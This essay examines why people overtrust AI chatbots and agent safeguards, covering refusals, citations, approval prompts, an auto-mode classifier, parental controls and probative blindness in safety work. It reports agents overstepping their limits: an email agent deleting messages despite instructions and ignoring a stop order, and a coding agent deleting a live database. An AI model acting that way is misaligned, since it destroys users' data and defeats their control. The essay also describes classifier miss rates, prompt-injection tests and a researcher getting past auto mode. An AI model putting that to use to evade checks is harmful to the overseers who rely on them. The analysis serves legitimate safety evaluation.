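The participants held about 2.2 conversations each. Someone who has had two conversations without a failure can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chatbot fails in less than 78% of them. If a chatbot misbehaved in half its conversations, a quarter of such users would still see no misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in one conversation out of 100, 98% of them would see none.

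A short trial is good evidence for people who think a chatbot may fail often. Someone who thinks it equally likely that a chatbot fails in 90% of conversations or in 1% should, after two conversations without a failure, be about 99% confident that it fails in only 1%. Some of the increase in trust that Tolsdorf and colleagues observed may therefore have been reasonable, if participants had expected frequent and blatant failures. But two conversations can hardly distinguish a chatbot that fails once in 100 conversations from one that fails once in 100,000.

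Users who pool their results can learn much more than any one of them could alone. If all 551 conversations had been free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about one in 180. But ordinary users don't pool their results, so each judges the chatbot by her own conversations.

These figures also hold only if a user would provoke the failure and recognise it. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a news story about the project, reports that many participants treated a session of trick questions as their own audit of the chatbot. They tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. Tolsdorf says in the story that lay users seem to lack effective ways to test a model systematically, particularly for subtler harms such as implicit bias.

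Skill affects how much a clean result is worth. Take a user who thinks there is a 70% chance that a chatbot has a certain bias. If the bias exists, her questions have a probability q of exposing it. After she has found nothing, the probability that the bias exists is

0.7(1 − q) / (0.7(1 − q) + 0.3)

If a user sees no bias in a chatbot's answers, but her questions had only a 10% chance of exposing the bias if it existed, she should lower her estimate that the chatbot is biased only slightly, to 68%. An expert who also sees no bias, but whose questions had an 80% chance of exposing it, can lower his estimate to 32%.

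Some biases are invisible in any single reply. If a chatbot recommends slightly lower salaries to women, a woman who asks what salary to request at an interview will get a figure that looks sensible. The bias appears only when someone sends the same question many times under male and female names and compares the averages. Other problems may take a long conversation to develop. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to measure whether chatbots encourage delusional and conspiratorial thinking. It also compared the public chat interfaces, which researchers almost never test, with the API that developers use. A user who tries two trick questions would be unlikely to see a problem that takes 20 turns to appear.

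### Tone, speed and usefulness

People have little direct evidence of whether a chatbot is safe, so they infer how far they can trust it from what they can see. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) describes this process with a model in which a system's real trustworthiness is hidden and people judge it from cues. Their judgement will be accurate if the cues are relevant and available, and if they notice them and weigh them correctly. Few users can get a chatbot's record of resisting attacks, which is a relevant cue, but all of them see its tone, which has little to do with its safety.

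According to the University of Maryland, a professional tone, fast replies and the presence of citations led participants to mistake competence for reliability. Speed is an especially poor guide to safety. It depends mainly on the size of the model and the computers it runs on, and a company could make its chatbot faster by removing a slow safety check.

A pleasant tone doesn't always make people gullible. In one experiment, people took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that was either polite or neutral and sometimes gave false information. Those with the polite chatbot were slightly better at spotting the false answers. People can also find a chatbot friendly without trusting chatbots much. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, rated its answers 5.2 out of 7 for warmth on average, but their trust in chatbots in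 general averaged only 3.4.

Usefulness may be a stronger influence. In a survey of 220 people about ChatGPT, users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information, but came to trust ChatGPT more when they saw advantages in using it. Usefulness is evidence of competence, which is a large part of what people need for many tasks. But usefulness can conflict with safety, because a chatbot that helps with everything will also help with harmful things.

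*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that advises voters, found that most interviewees had some idea of chatbots' limits beforehand, but few doubted this one's claims. One interviewee had never used such a system and had a negative attitude to AI, but trusted this one because it appeared competent. In the survey, 9.9% of respondents felt that it portrayed some parties somewhat more positively than others, and 1.6% much more positively.

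The majority who saw no bias may have been right. None of the interviewees could recall a specific falsehood either. This could mean that the chatbot made no mistakes, or that voters who wanted advice didn't know the parties' programmes well enough to notice any.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies, but the user normally sees only one. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) proposes that a single, definitive-looking reply leads people to assume that the system is certain and that there is one correct answer. Tolsdorf and colleagues likewise suspect that their participants treated replies as deliberate and reasoned. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fifth of its replies to a question, a user who asks once has an 80% chance of a harmless reply. If she asks ten times in separate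 conversations, she has an 89% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply. But few people would think to repeat a question after getting a sensible answer.

Even a tool meant to make users more careful can mislead them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a program that checks a chatbot's replies during a conversation and warns the user about risks. When it found nothing, it displayed "No issues detected", and some participants took this to mean that the reply was correct or safe. The message was accurate, but how much it should reassure users depends on how many issues the program misses. Displaying nothing might not solve the problem, because users accustomed to warnings can take the absence of one the same way.

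### Citations that nobody checks

Citations seem to be better evidence than tone, because a reader can check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the consulting firm Deloitte, tested what happens when citations are irrelevant to the answer. Participants put questions to a commercial chatbot and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. The researchers asked participants how trustworthy each answer was and recorded whether they moved the mouse over a citation to check it.

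Participants rated answers with citations higher than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They rated answers with accurate citations highest. People who checked citations tended to give lower ratings than people who didn't.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* predicted this pattern from the idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On this view, a citation raises trust because it offers a chance to check, and people who already trust the answer don't take that chance. The result fits this view, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people who looked at the citations trusted the answer less because some citations had nothing to do with it. Participants chose whether to check, so the experiment cannot show how much of the lower trust came before the check and how much resulted from it. The study also measured trustworthiness with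 a single question and counted moving a mouse over a citation as checking it, which is much less thorough than reading the source.

People who carry over their habits from published articles will trust a chatbot's citations too much. It is often reasonable to trust a cited claim in an article without checking it, because someone else will. If one reader in 50 checks a citation, an article with 1,000 readers will have about 20 checkers, and any of them can complain in public. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, so at the same rate there is a 2% chance that anyone will check the citation. A reader who discovers that it is irrelevant has no easy way to tell others who received similar answers.

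A citation can at most support the accuracy of the answer it appears in. It provides no evidence about how the chatbot handles private information or whether it would help an attacker.

### Refusals

A refusal is the most visible sign that a chatbot has safeguards. Most research on how users see refusals has asked whether they find them annoying, not whether refusals make them feel safe. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 query-response pairs, eight each, with responses ranging from flat refusals to full answers. The style of the response strongly affected how people perceived it, while the user's actual motive for asking had almost no effect. Partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information without details that someone could act on, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

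This is useful to designers, because a chatbot that turns away innocent people is a real problem. But partial compliance may not be safe. Two replies may seem equally tactful even though only one leaves out the dangerous step, and a reader without expert knowledge could not tell which, so a company that chose its refusal style by user ratings alone would be selecting for tact rather than safety.

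Users in *Recourse for reclamation* (2024), a study of chatbots with safety filters, interpreted refusals in very different ways. One felt "stonewalled", another treated a refusal as a cue to start the conversation again, and a third wanted to work out which questions about identity would get past the filter. Even users with no bad intentions can react in these ways, and these reactions teach them to rephrase a request until it works. One participant had not realised that the researchers were editing the chatbot's replies. A safeguard that users don't notice may protect them without affecting their trust.

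A refusal shows that the chatbot declined one request, worded in one way. Many people test a chatbot by asking for something plainly forbidden, such as a recipe for a bomb. Suppose that 95% of careful makers' chatbots refuse this request, and 90% of careless makers' chatbots do too, because blocking it is easy and everyone tries it. If a user began by thinking the two kinds equally likely, a refusal should raise her confidence that she has a careful maker's chatbot only to

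0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

If the chatbot supplies the recipe, her confidence should fall to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 33%

Asking a chatbot how to build a bomb is worthwhile because it can expose a bad one, but a refusal is very weak evidence of safety, since even careless makers are likely to block that request. A user would learn more from a more obscure request if careless makers had not thought to block it. A well-known test becomes less informative as makers prepare for it.

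A chatbot's refusals on one subject are a poor guide to how it handles others. A 2026 comparison of how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories found that safeguards are often very selective. They appeared to focus on keeping the products from seeming racist and on subjects of national trauma, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chatbots varied markedly in their resistance to other theories. A user who tried only the best-known theories could greatly overestimate a chatbot's safeguards.

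### Sham help from an AI

In all these cases, users saw the chatbot do something, whereas in placebo experiments, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when there is none. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch et al., 2022) reports two such experiments, in which 369 and 100 participants solved word puzzles. Some believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to support them, but everyone faced the same difficulty and received no support. Those who believed in the AI expected to do better, and still thought so after they had finished. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this was a correlation, and it may have arisen because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

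In 2023, Kloft and colleagues tried to lower such expectations by telling some participants in a letter-recognition task that an AI would make their performance worse. Participants expected to do well anyway, and they performed somewhat better with the sham AI than without it, whichever description they had read. The researchers attributed this advantage to participants gathering more information before they answered. A replication confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. These results suggest that a sentence of text may not be enough to correct overconfidence, which fits the weak effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found for warning labels.

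A placebo study from May 2026 found that belief in the AI raised people's expectations but did not change the outcomes of the interaction.

Another 2023 experiment, by Villa and colleagues, bears more directly on protection. Participants played a card game in which turning over more cards could win more points but also risked a loss. The researchers told them that a device would improve their thinking with inaudible sounds, but it played none. Participants who expected more from the device took greater risks. The experiment was small, and the device was supposed to improve thinking rather than protect anyone, but the result illustrates how belief in useless help could lead someone into danger.

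### Explanations without content

A system can also reassure people by giving a reason that contains no information. The psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz showed something similar between people in 1978. An experimenter asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier and gave either no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"). The table shows how many people agreed.

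| Reason | Small favour | Larger favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in a program that recommends meals. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but says nothing about how the system reached its decision, such as "We chose this dish because our algorithm selected it for you." The study divided 30 people into three groups, which saw no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust.

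With so few participants, similar averages are weak evidence that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. If each group had ten people, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups would extend almost a full standard deviation on either side of the observed difference. Real explanations could have been considerably better or worse without a clear difference appearing in the results.

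In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which participants estimated numbers using advice that ChatGPT had written in advance. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation or when they could ask for one. A good explanation should have this effect because it lets people judge the reasoning, but a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong number as easily as for a right one.

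The placebo and explanation experiments concern performance and advice, so applying them to safety is an inference. Someone who expects to do well at a puzzle may concentrate harder and do better, which makes the belief partly true. But believing in a content filter cannot make it catch more, and can only change what the user does, such as how much she tells the chatbot or whether she checks its medical advice.

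The stakes may matter as well. In the photocopier study, the empty reason no longer increased compliance once the favour was larger, perhaps because people then paid more attention to it. Users might question an empty safety claim when they ask about a drug dose but accept it without thought when they want a recipe. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same chatbot, telling a random half that a safety filter was checking its replies, and counting how often each group verified an answer in serious and trivial cases. If the half told about the filter verified fewer answers, the announcement alone would have made them less careful, whether or not the filter existed.

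## Safeguards that depend on the user: approval prompts, instructions and parental controls

Some safeguards, unlike content filters, protect people only if the user takes some action, such as reading a request before approving it. How well these safeguards work depends partly on how people behave, so testing the software alone cannot establish their efficacy.

### How an approval prompt prevents harm

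A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. A wrong command can delete files or publish a password. A permission prompt pauses the agent before a command runs and shows the user the command to approve or refuse. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or give up.

For a prompt to stop a dangerous command, it has to appear, the user has to read it, and she has to recognise the danger. If she refuses every command that she recognises as dangerous, then

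share stopped = P(prompt appears) × P(she reads it) × P(she recognises the danger)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With probabilities of 90%, 50% and 60%, prompts would stop 27% of dangerous commands.

Approval prompts are designed on the assumption that people read the hundredth prompt of the day as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers 500. Each routine request uses up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones, yet most people would call the second safeguard safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both see approval fatigue, the habit of approving without scrutiny, as a core weakness of prompts.

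Even a user who reads every prompt may not recognise the danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show the raw command on a single line, which tells users very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but doesn't show what the file does. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and weak review by the user played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems.

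### What users do with prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. At some point, 62% of users have worked with prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

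The 97% figure is weak evidence that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. But the rejected plans show that users are willing to stop the agent when they have something they can judge.

The sessions without prompts are better evidence of how much people value the safeguard, because these users gave it up to save time. Some of them may have had other protection, such as a sandbox.

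In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 software practitioners described how they handle approval prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people tend to describe themselves favourably. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

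Roughly three quarters of them also said they look harder at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. This makes sense if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it fails when the danger is hidden behind a harmless file name in the prompt.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

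Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

With so many participants, chance is very unlikely to explain the low overall figure (95% interval about 12% to 16%). However, the testers may not have behaved as developers would. They were in a test environment with none of their own work to lose, so some may have approved a command they would have refused in their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful, which would make the real figure even lower.

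Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support replacing prompts with an automated check. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, and so were more likely to meet the dangerous one late, the fall from 17% to 5% would partly reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

People were much more vigilant in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

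Their task was easier because the prompts were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned an action nobody had asked for. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in a long series. Some of Yan's participants may also have been happy with the extra help, since 88% of this group let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight. Together, the experiments suggest that people can review a short list of plain questions fairly well, but not a long stream of commands.

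Asking less often might therefore protect people better. Suppose that a developer who sees every command stops 5% of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that a more selective system leaves out 40% of dangerous commands by mistake, but keeps her alert enough to stop 17% of the rest. She would then stop

0.6 × 17% ≈ 10%

which is twice as many.

How a system reduces the number of questions also matters. Yan let another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules, and blocked fewer of the seven overall.

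People who had set rules may have felt protected and so taken less care, a form of risk compensation. The experiment cannot confirm this, because their rules also determined which actions they had to judge.

### The classifier that replaced the prompts

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, takes most of these decisions away from the user. It became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

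According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system automatically allows actions that only read information and edits to files within the project, which users can review and undo. An AI classifier judges all other actions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons about whether to block it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

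The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands from the tester study (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed. Using both would have raised the block rate to just 89.6%, so a person who clicks through prompts adds very little to a working classifier.

A classifier is also easier to verify than a person, since anyone with access can run thousands of cases through it and it doesn't get tired. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier and reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. The second round of tests included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was probably more than memorisation.

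Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the company's latest models, so the test cannot show how much protection auto mode added.

The same evaluation was more informative about OpenAI's equivalent. Attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automated review. Its efficacy against these attacks was therefore

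1 − 5.83/19.03 ≈ 69%

OpenAI has since updated that safeguard, so the figure may be out of date. The attacks were also designed for an older Claude model, and attackers can adapt. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August a security researcher got past auto mode in most of a handful of attempts.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages exclude sessions that weren't flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, such harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. People may also choose different modes for different kinds of work.

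### Why the miss rates differ so much

An independent test produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an early version of auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each made the user's aim clear, but not exactly what the agent was allowed to touch. In a real example from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and it began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on her own computer.

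| What the classifier had to judge | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped | 17% |
| Actions following the 128 ambiguous requests | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never examined. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unauthorised actions. Together with the percentages in the paper, these counts imply that 51 of the 142 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the actions it did examine, so having it check the file edits too would have helped only a little, unless it also became better at judging ambiguous cases.

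The larger problem was deciding what the user had agreed to. Anthropic examined the classifier's mistakes in real cases and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Every request in the independent test was ambiguous about consent, whereas the commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between 81% and 17% to the choice of cases and see no contradiction.

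A developer's own miss rate depends on her mix of work. If 10% of the dangerous actions she faces are ambiguous and the classifier misses 81% of those and 11% of the rest, it misses

0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 11% = 18%

If half of the requests are ambiguous, the figure rises to 46%. Users can't tell which figure applies to them without knowing how often their own requests leave the limits unclear.

The 17% figure is also uncertain, because with only 52 cases its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The independent test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether the destination for a piece of code is public. Measuring how much this helps would require repeating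 the 128 requests.

A stricter classifier would also block more legitimate work. The existing one blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's ordinary traffic, but in the independent test it blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it examined and still missed most of the unauthorised ones.

The tester study gives fairly good evidence that the classifier is better than hurried human review at catching obvious dangers. There is no similar comparison for ambiguous requests, where a careful user has an advantage because she knows what she meant. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and says that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

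### Written instructions as a safeguard

Users also try to control agents by telling them what not to do. In *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts how a director of AI security at Meta set up an agent to sort her email in February 2026. It deleted many messages without warning, and she later said that she had to rush home to unplug it. Yan describes what appears to be the same incident and adds that the user had told the agent to "confirm before acting". It also didn't stop when she told it to.

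In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported a similar failure with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database.

An instruction of this kind is text that the agent takes into account, along with the task and everything else it has read, when it chooses its next action. If it chooses to delete something anyway, the instruction cannot stop it. With technical permissions, a mail server that gives the agent no right to delete messages will refuse the command whatever the agent decides.

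Even a very obedient agent can become dangerous over a long task. Suppose that an agent follows an instruction 99.9% of the time and has 500 independent opportunities to break it. The probability that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A user who has watched the agent ask permission 50 times may feel sure that it always will. But by the rule of three, her experience is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

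Some failures come from vague requests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents based on various models consistently overstepped when a harmless instruction didn't specify its target or limits. Clearer wording should help, but the instructions to "confirm before acting" and to make no changes were already fairly clear.

The two incidents show that a clear instruction is not enough when a mistake would be hard to undo. After the database incident, Replit announced that it would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. Permission to move messages into a folder but not to delete them would serve the same purpose for an inbox. Two incidents cannot show how often instructions fail, however, and Kayser-Bril warns that a list of disasters may be cherry-picked from a large number of successful uses.

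### Parental controls and age prediction

Parents who rely on parental controls often aren't there when the controls have to work. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, a parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and the teenager has to accept. The parent can then set quiet hours or switch off features such as image generation, but cannot read the conversations. To learn of a problem, parents depend on the teenager to tell them or on OpenAI to send an alert.

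*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested these alerts with a simulated child's account linked to a parent's email address. Adults on the research team entered prompts about seven kinds of risk and monitored the parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes triggered an alert, most often for physical harm, but those about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware never did.

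The chatbot did better than the alerts and better than older models. It gave few inappropriate replies, and most of those were about health and pornography. It also refused some harmless homework questions, for example about anatomy, without telling the parent.

A parent can therefore learn something from the absence of alerts about some dangers and nothing about others. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her son has discussed harming himself with the chatbot, and that such conversations trigger an alert 40% of the time. If she hears nothing, the probability falls to

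0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 6%

If she also thinks there is a 10% chance that he has asked for help with fraud, and fraud never triggers an alert, her estimate should still be 10% after a year without alerts. Ersoz and colleagues warn that families who rely only on the emails may have an "exaggerated sense of security" about such subjects.

The test is limited because an AI model wrote the opening prompts, and real children may phrase things differently. Another model did most of the judging, although people checked some of its decisions. Since the test, OpenAI has also extended the alerts to more situations in which a teenager may urgently need an adult, including when it bans a linked account for violent activity. OpenAI's *Nouveau : contrôles parentaux* describes this change, made in July 2026.

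A second test, by the Family Online Safety Institute in November 2025, also used a simulated teenager's account. It found weaknesses in how ChatGPT established age, as well as delays before controls took effect and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). The test predates ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger default protections that OpenAI began releasing in August 2026. OpenAI still cautions that changes to the controls may not take effect immediately and that some apply only to new conversations.

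The new version also covers some teenagers whose parents have never linked an account. It can turn on automatically when OpenAI's age prediction system estimates that a user is under 18, based on signals such as the topics discussed, the times of use and the age of the account. OpenAI admits that the system makes mistakes.

A parent couldn't tell from an accuracy figure for such a system whether it had recognised her own child as a teenager. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would protect 90 teenagers, leave ten with the adult version and restrict 45 adults, so it would be right about 94.5% of users. The parent can find out whether her child is one of the ten by looking at the account.

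Parents who treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong rely on the alerts more than either test justifies. Neither test shows how common this is, because both examined the product rather than what parents do. The number of linked accounts alone would not show it either, since a parent can link accounts and still talk regularly with her child about what the chatbot tells him.

*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) describes the available controls as probably insufficient and mostly coarse, limited to whether, when and where a child can use AI. Parents want features that let them step in promptly and understand what their children are doing. Ersoz and colleagues recommend telling parents exactly which subjects trigger an alert. OpenAI could correct some misplaced confidence this way without improving any filter.

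## How developers' safety work can create more confidence than knowledge

A parent who gets no alerts from ChatGPT may conclude that her child is safe, although some dangers never trigger an alert. Developers can make the same mistake about their own tests. A company that tests a system and finds nothing wrong usually becomes more confident in it, whether or not the tests could have revealed a problem.

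### Three roles of safety activity

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, studied this mistake in aviation, oil drilling and other industries. They distinguish three roles that a safety activity can have:

- Ensurance makes the system itself safer, for example by adding a second way to shut it down.
- Assessment improves people's knowledge of how safe it is.
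- Assurance demonstrates its safety, often to people who took no part in the other work.

One activity can have several roles. For example, an AI developer might attack its own chatbot (assessment), repair the weakness it finds (ensurance) and publish the results (assurance).

Regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. When that assumption is false, Rae and Alexander call the activity probatively blind ("probative" means serving as evidence). In their definition, people gain confidence from the activity that is "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". This has three elements:

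1. An organisation carries out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
2. People intend or believe that the activity will provide new information about safety.
3. The organisation's belief about safety does not change as a result.

Only the beliefs of the people who make the key decisions count. An engineer may learn a great deal from a test, but the organisation has learned nothing if the manager who approves the launch never hears about the result.

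### Gaining confidence without changing a belief

The definition seems to conflict with its third element, because people who gain confidence from an activity have presumably changed their belief. One way to resolve this is to separate a conclusion from how certain people are of it. Managers who thought a system was safe before a review, and still think so afterwards, have the same conclusion and make the same decisions. But they may now be more certain of it and stop looking for problems.

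The third element, as written, doesn't fit all of Rae and Alexander's own examples. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and four people died on projects it had funded. Officials had discussed training and worker safety while planning the scheme, but after several risk workshops both were missing from the list of risks. Rae and Alexander call this "retrograde probative amnesia". The example doesn't fit because the officials' beliefs did change, for the worse.

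The third element is also too broad. If an organisation is rightly confident that its system is safe, a thorough test should leave its view roughly unchanged, and that isn't blindness.

A better question is how much confidence the result justified. Suppose that managers are 90% sure a system is safe, and that a review of this kind gives a clean result for 98% of safe systems and 95% of dangerous ones. After a clean result, they should be

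0.9 × 0.98 / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 90.3%

sure. If they feel 99% sure, nearly all of the increase is unjustified. But if the review would have caught nine out of ten dangerous systems, 99% would be about right. As with lax and strict audits, the two reviews could end with identical reports.

### The Boeing 787 battery

In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a parked Boeing 787 in Boston. Nine days later a battery on another 787 failed in flight and forced an emergency landing. In both cases a short circuit in one cell had spread to its neighbours.

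The battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had tested for this in November 2006 by driving a steel nail through a cell. It concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread or cause a fire. But the company had properly documented only one such test, and had run it below the battery's maximum operating temperature, on a development unit instead of the final design.

Thales, which designed the subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the American aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The resulting assessment put the chance that a cell would vent smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Both incidents happened within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. At the claimed rate, the expected number of incidents in that time was at most

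52,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.0000052

or about a one in 190,000 chance of seeing even one. Several organisations had endorsed the assessment, but their endorsements all depended on the same few tests.

GS Yuasa also had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, none of which had overheated in this way. That record was consistent, by the rule of three, with a failure rate of up to about one cell in 4,700. It was enough to make everyone expect good news, but far too little to support the official figure. The company also scanned every battery for defects, but the scans' resolution was too low to show them.

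In some of Rae and Alexander's other cases, people did find signs of danger but explained them away. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, three laboratory tests showed that the cement for the well was unstable, but staff blamed the tests. In 2003, foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Managers had asked engineers to prove that the damage was dangerous rather than to prove that the shuttle was safe.

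Rae and Alexander chose four incidents that investigators had documented well, and they present their explanations as cautious hypotheses. They did not study similar projects that ended without an accident, so the cases show that probative blindness happens, but not how common it is or how much it raises the risk of disaster.

### Why organisations value safety work that prevents no harm

An uninformative activity can continue without anyone being dishonest. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define safety work as the activities an organisation carries out mainly to manage safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. A meeting about ladders is safety work whether or not it prevents falls.

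Organisations find it extremely hard to measure how safe their work is, so they offer evidence of their safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that organisations may need it even when it prevents no injuries. Without it, they could not convince others that they were doing enough for safety, and so could not pursue their main business.

Safety work comes in four kinds, which might look like this at an AI company:

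| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | To affirm that people value safety | The chief executive opens a meeting with a talk about safety |
| Demonstrated | To prove safety to outsiders | The company publishes test results with a new model |
| Administrative | To set and follow rules | Staff complete a form before each evaluation |
| Physical | To change the working environment | An engineer disconnects a test computer from the network |

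Only physical safety work acts directly on the danger. The other kinds can still prevent harm if they lead someone to change something. For instance, a question on the form might prompt the engineer to check the connection.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrate on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work, and have difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice.

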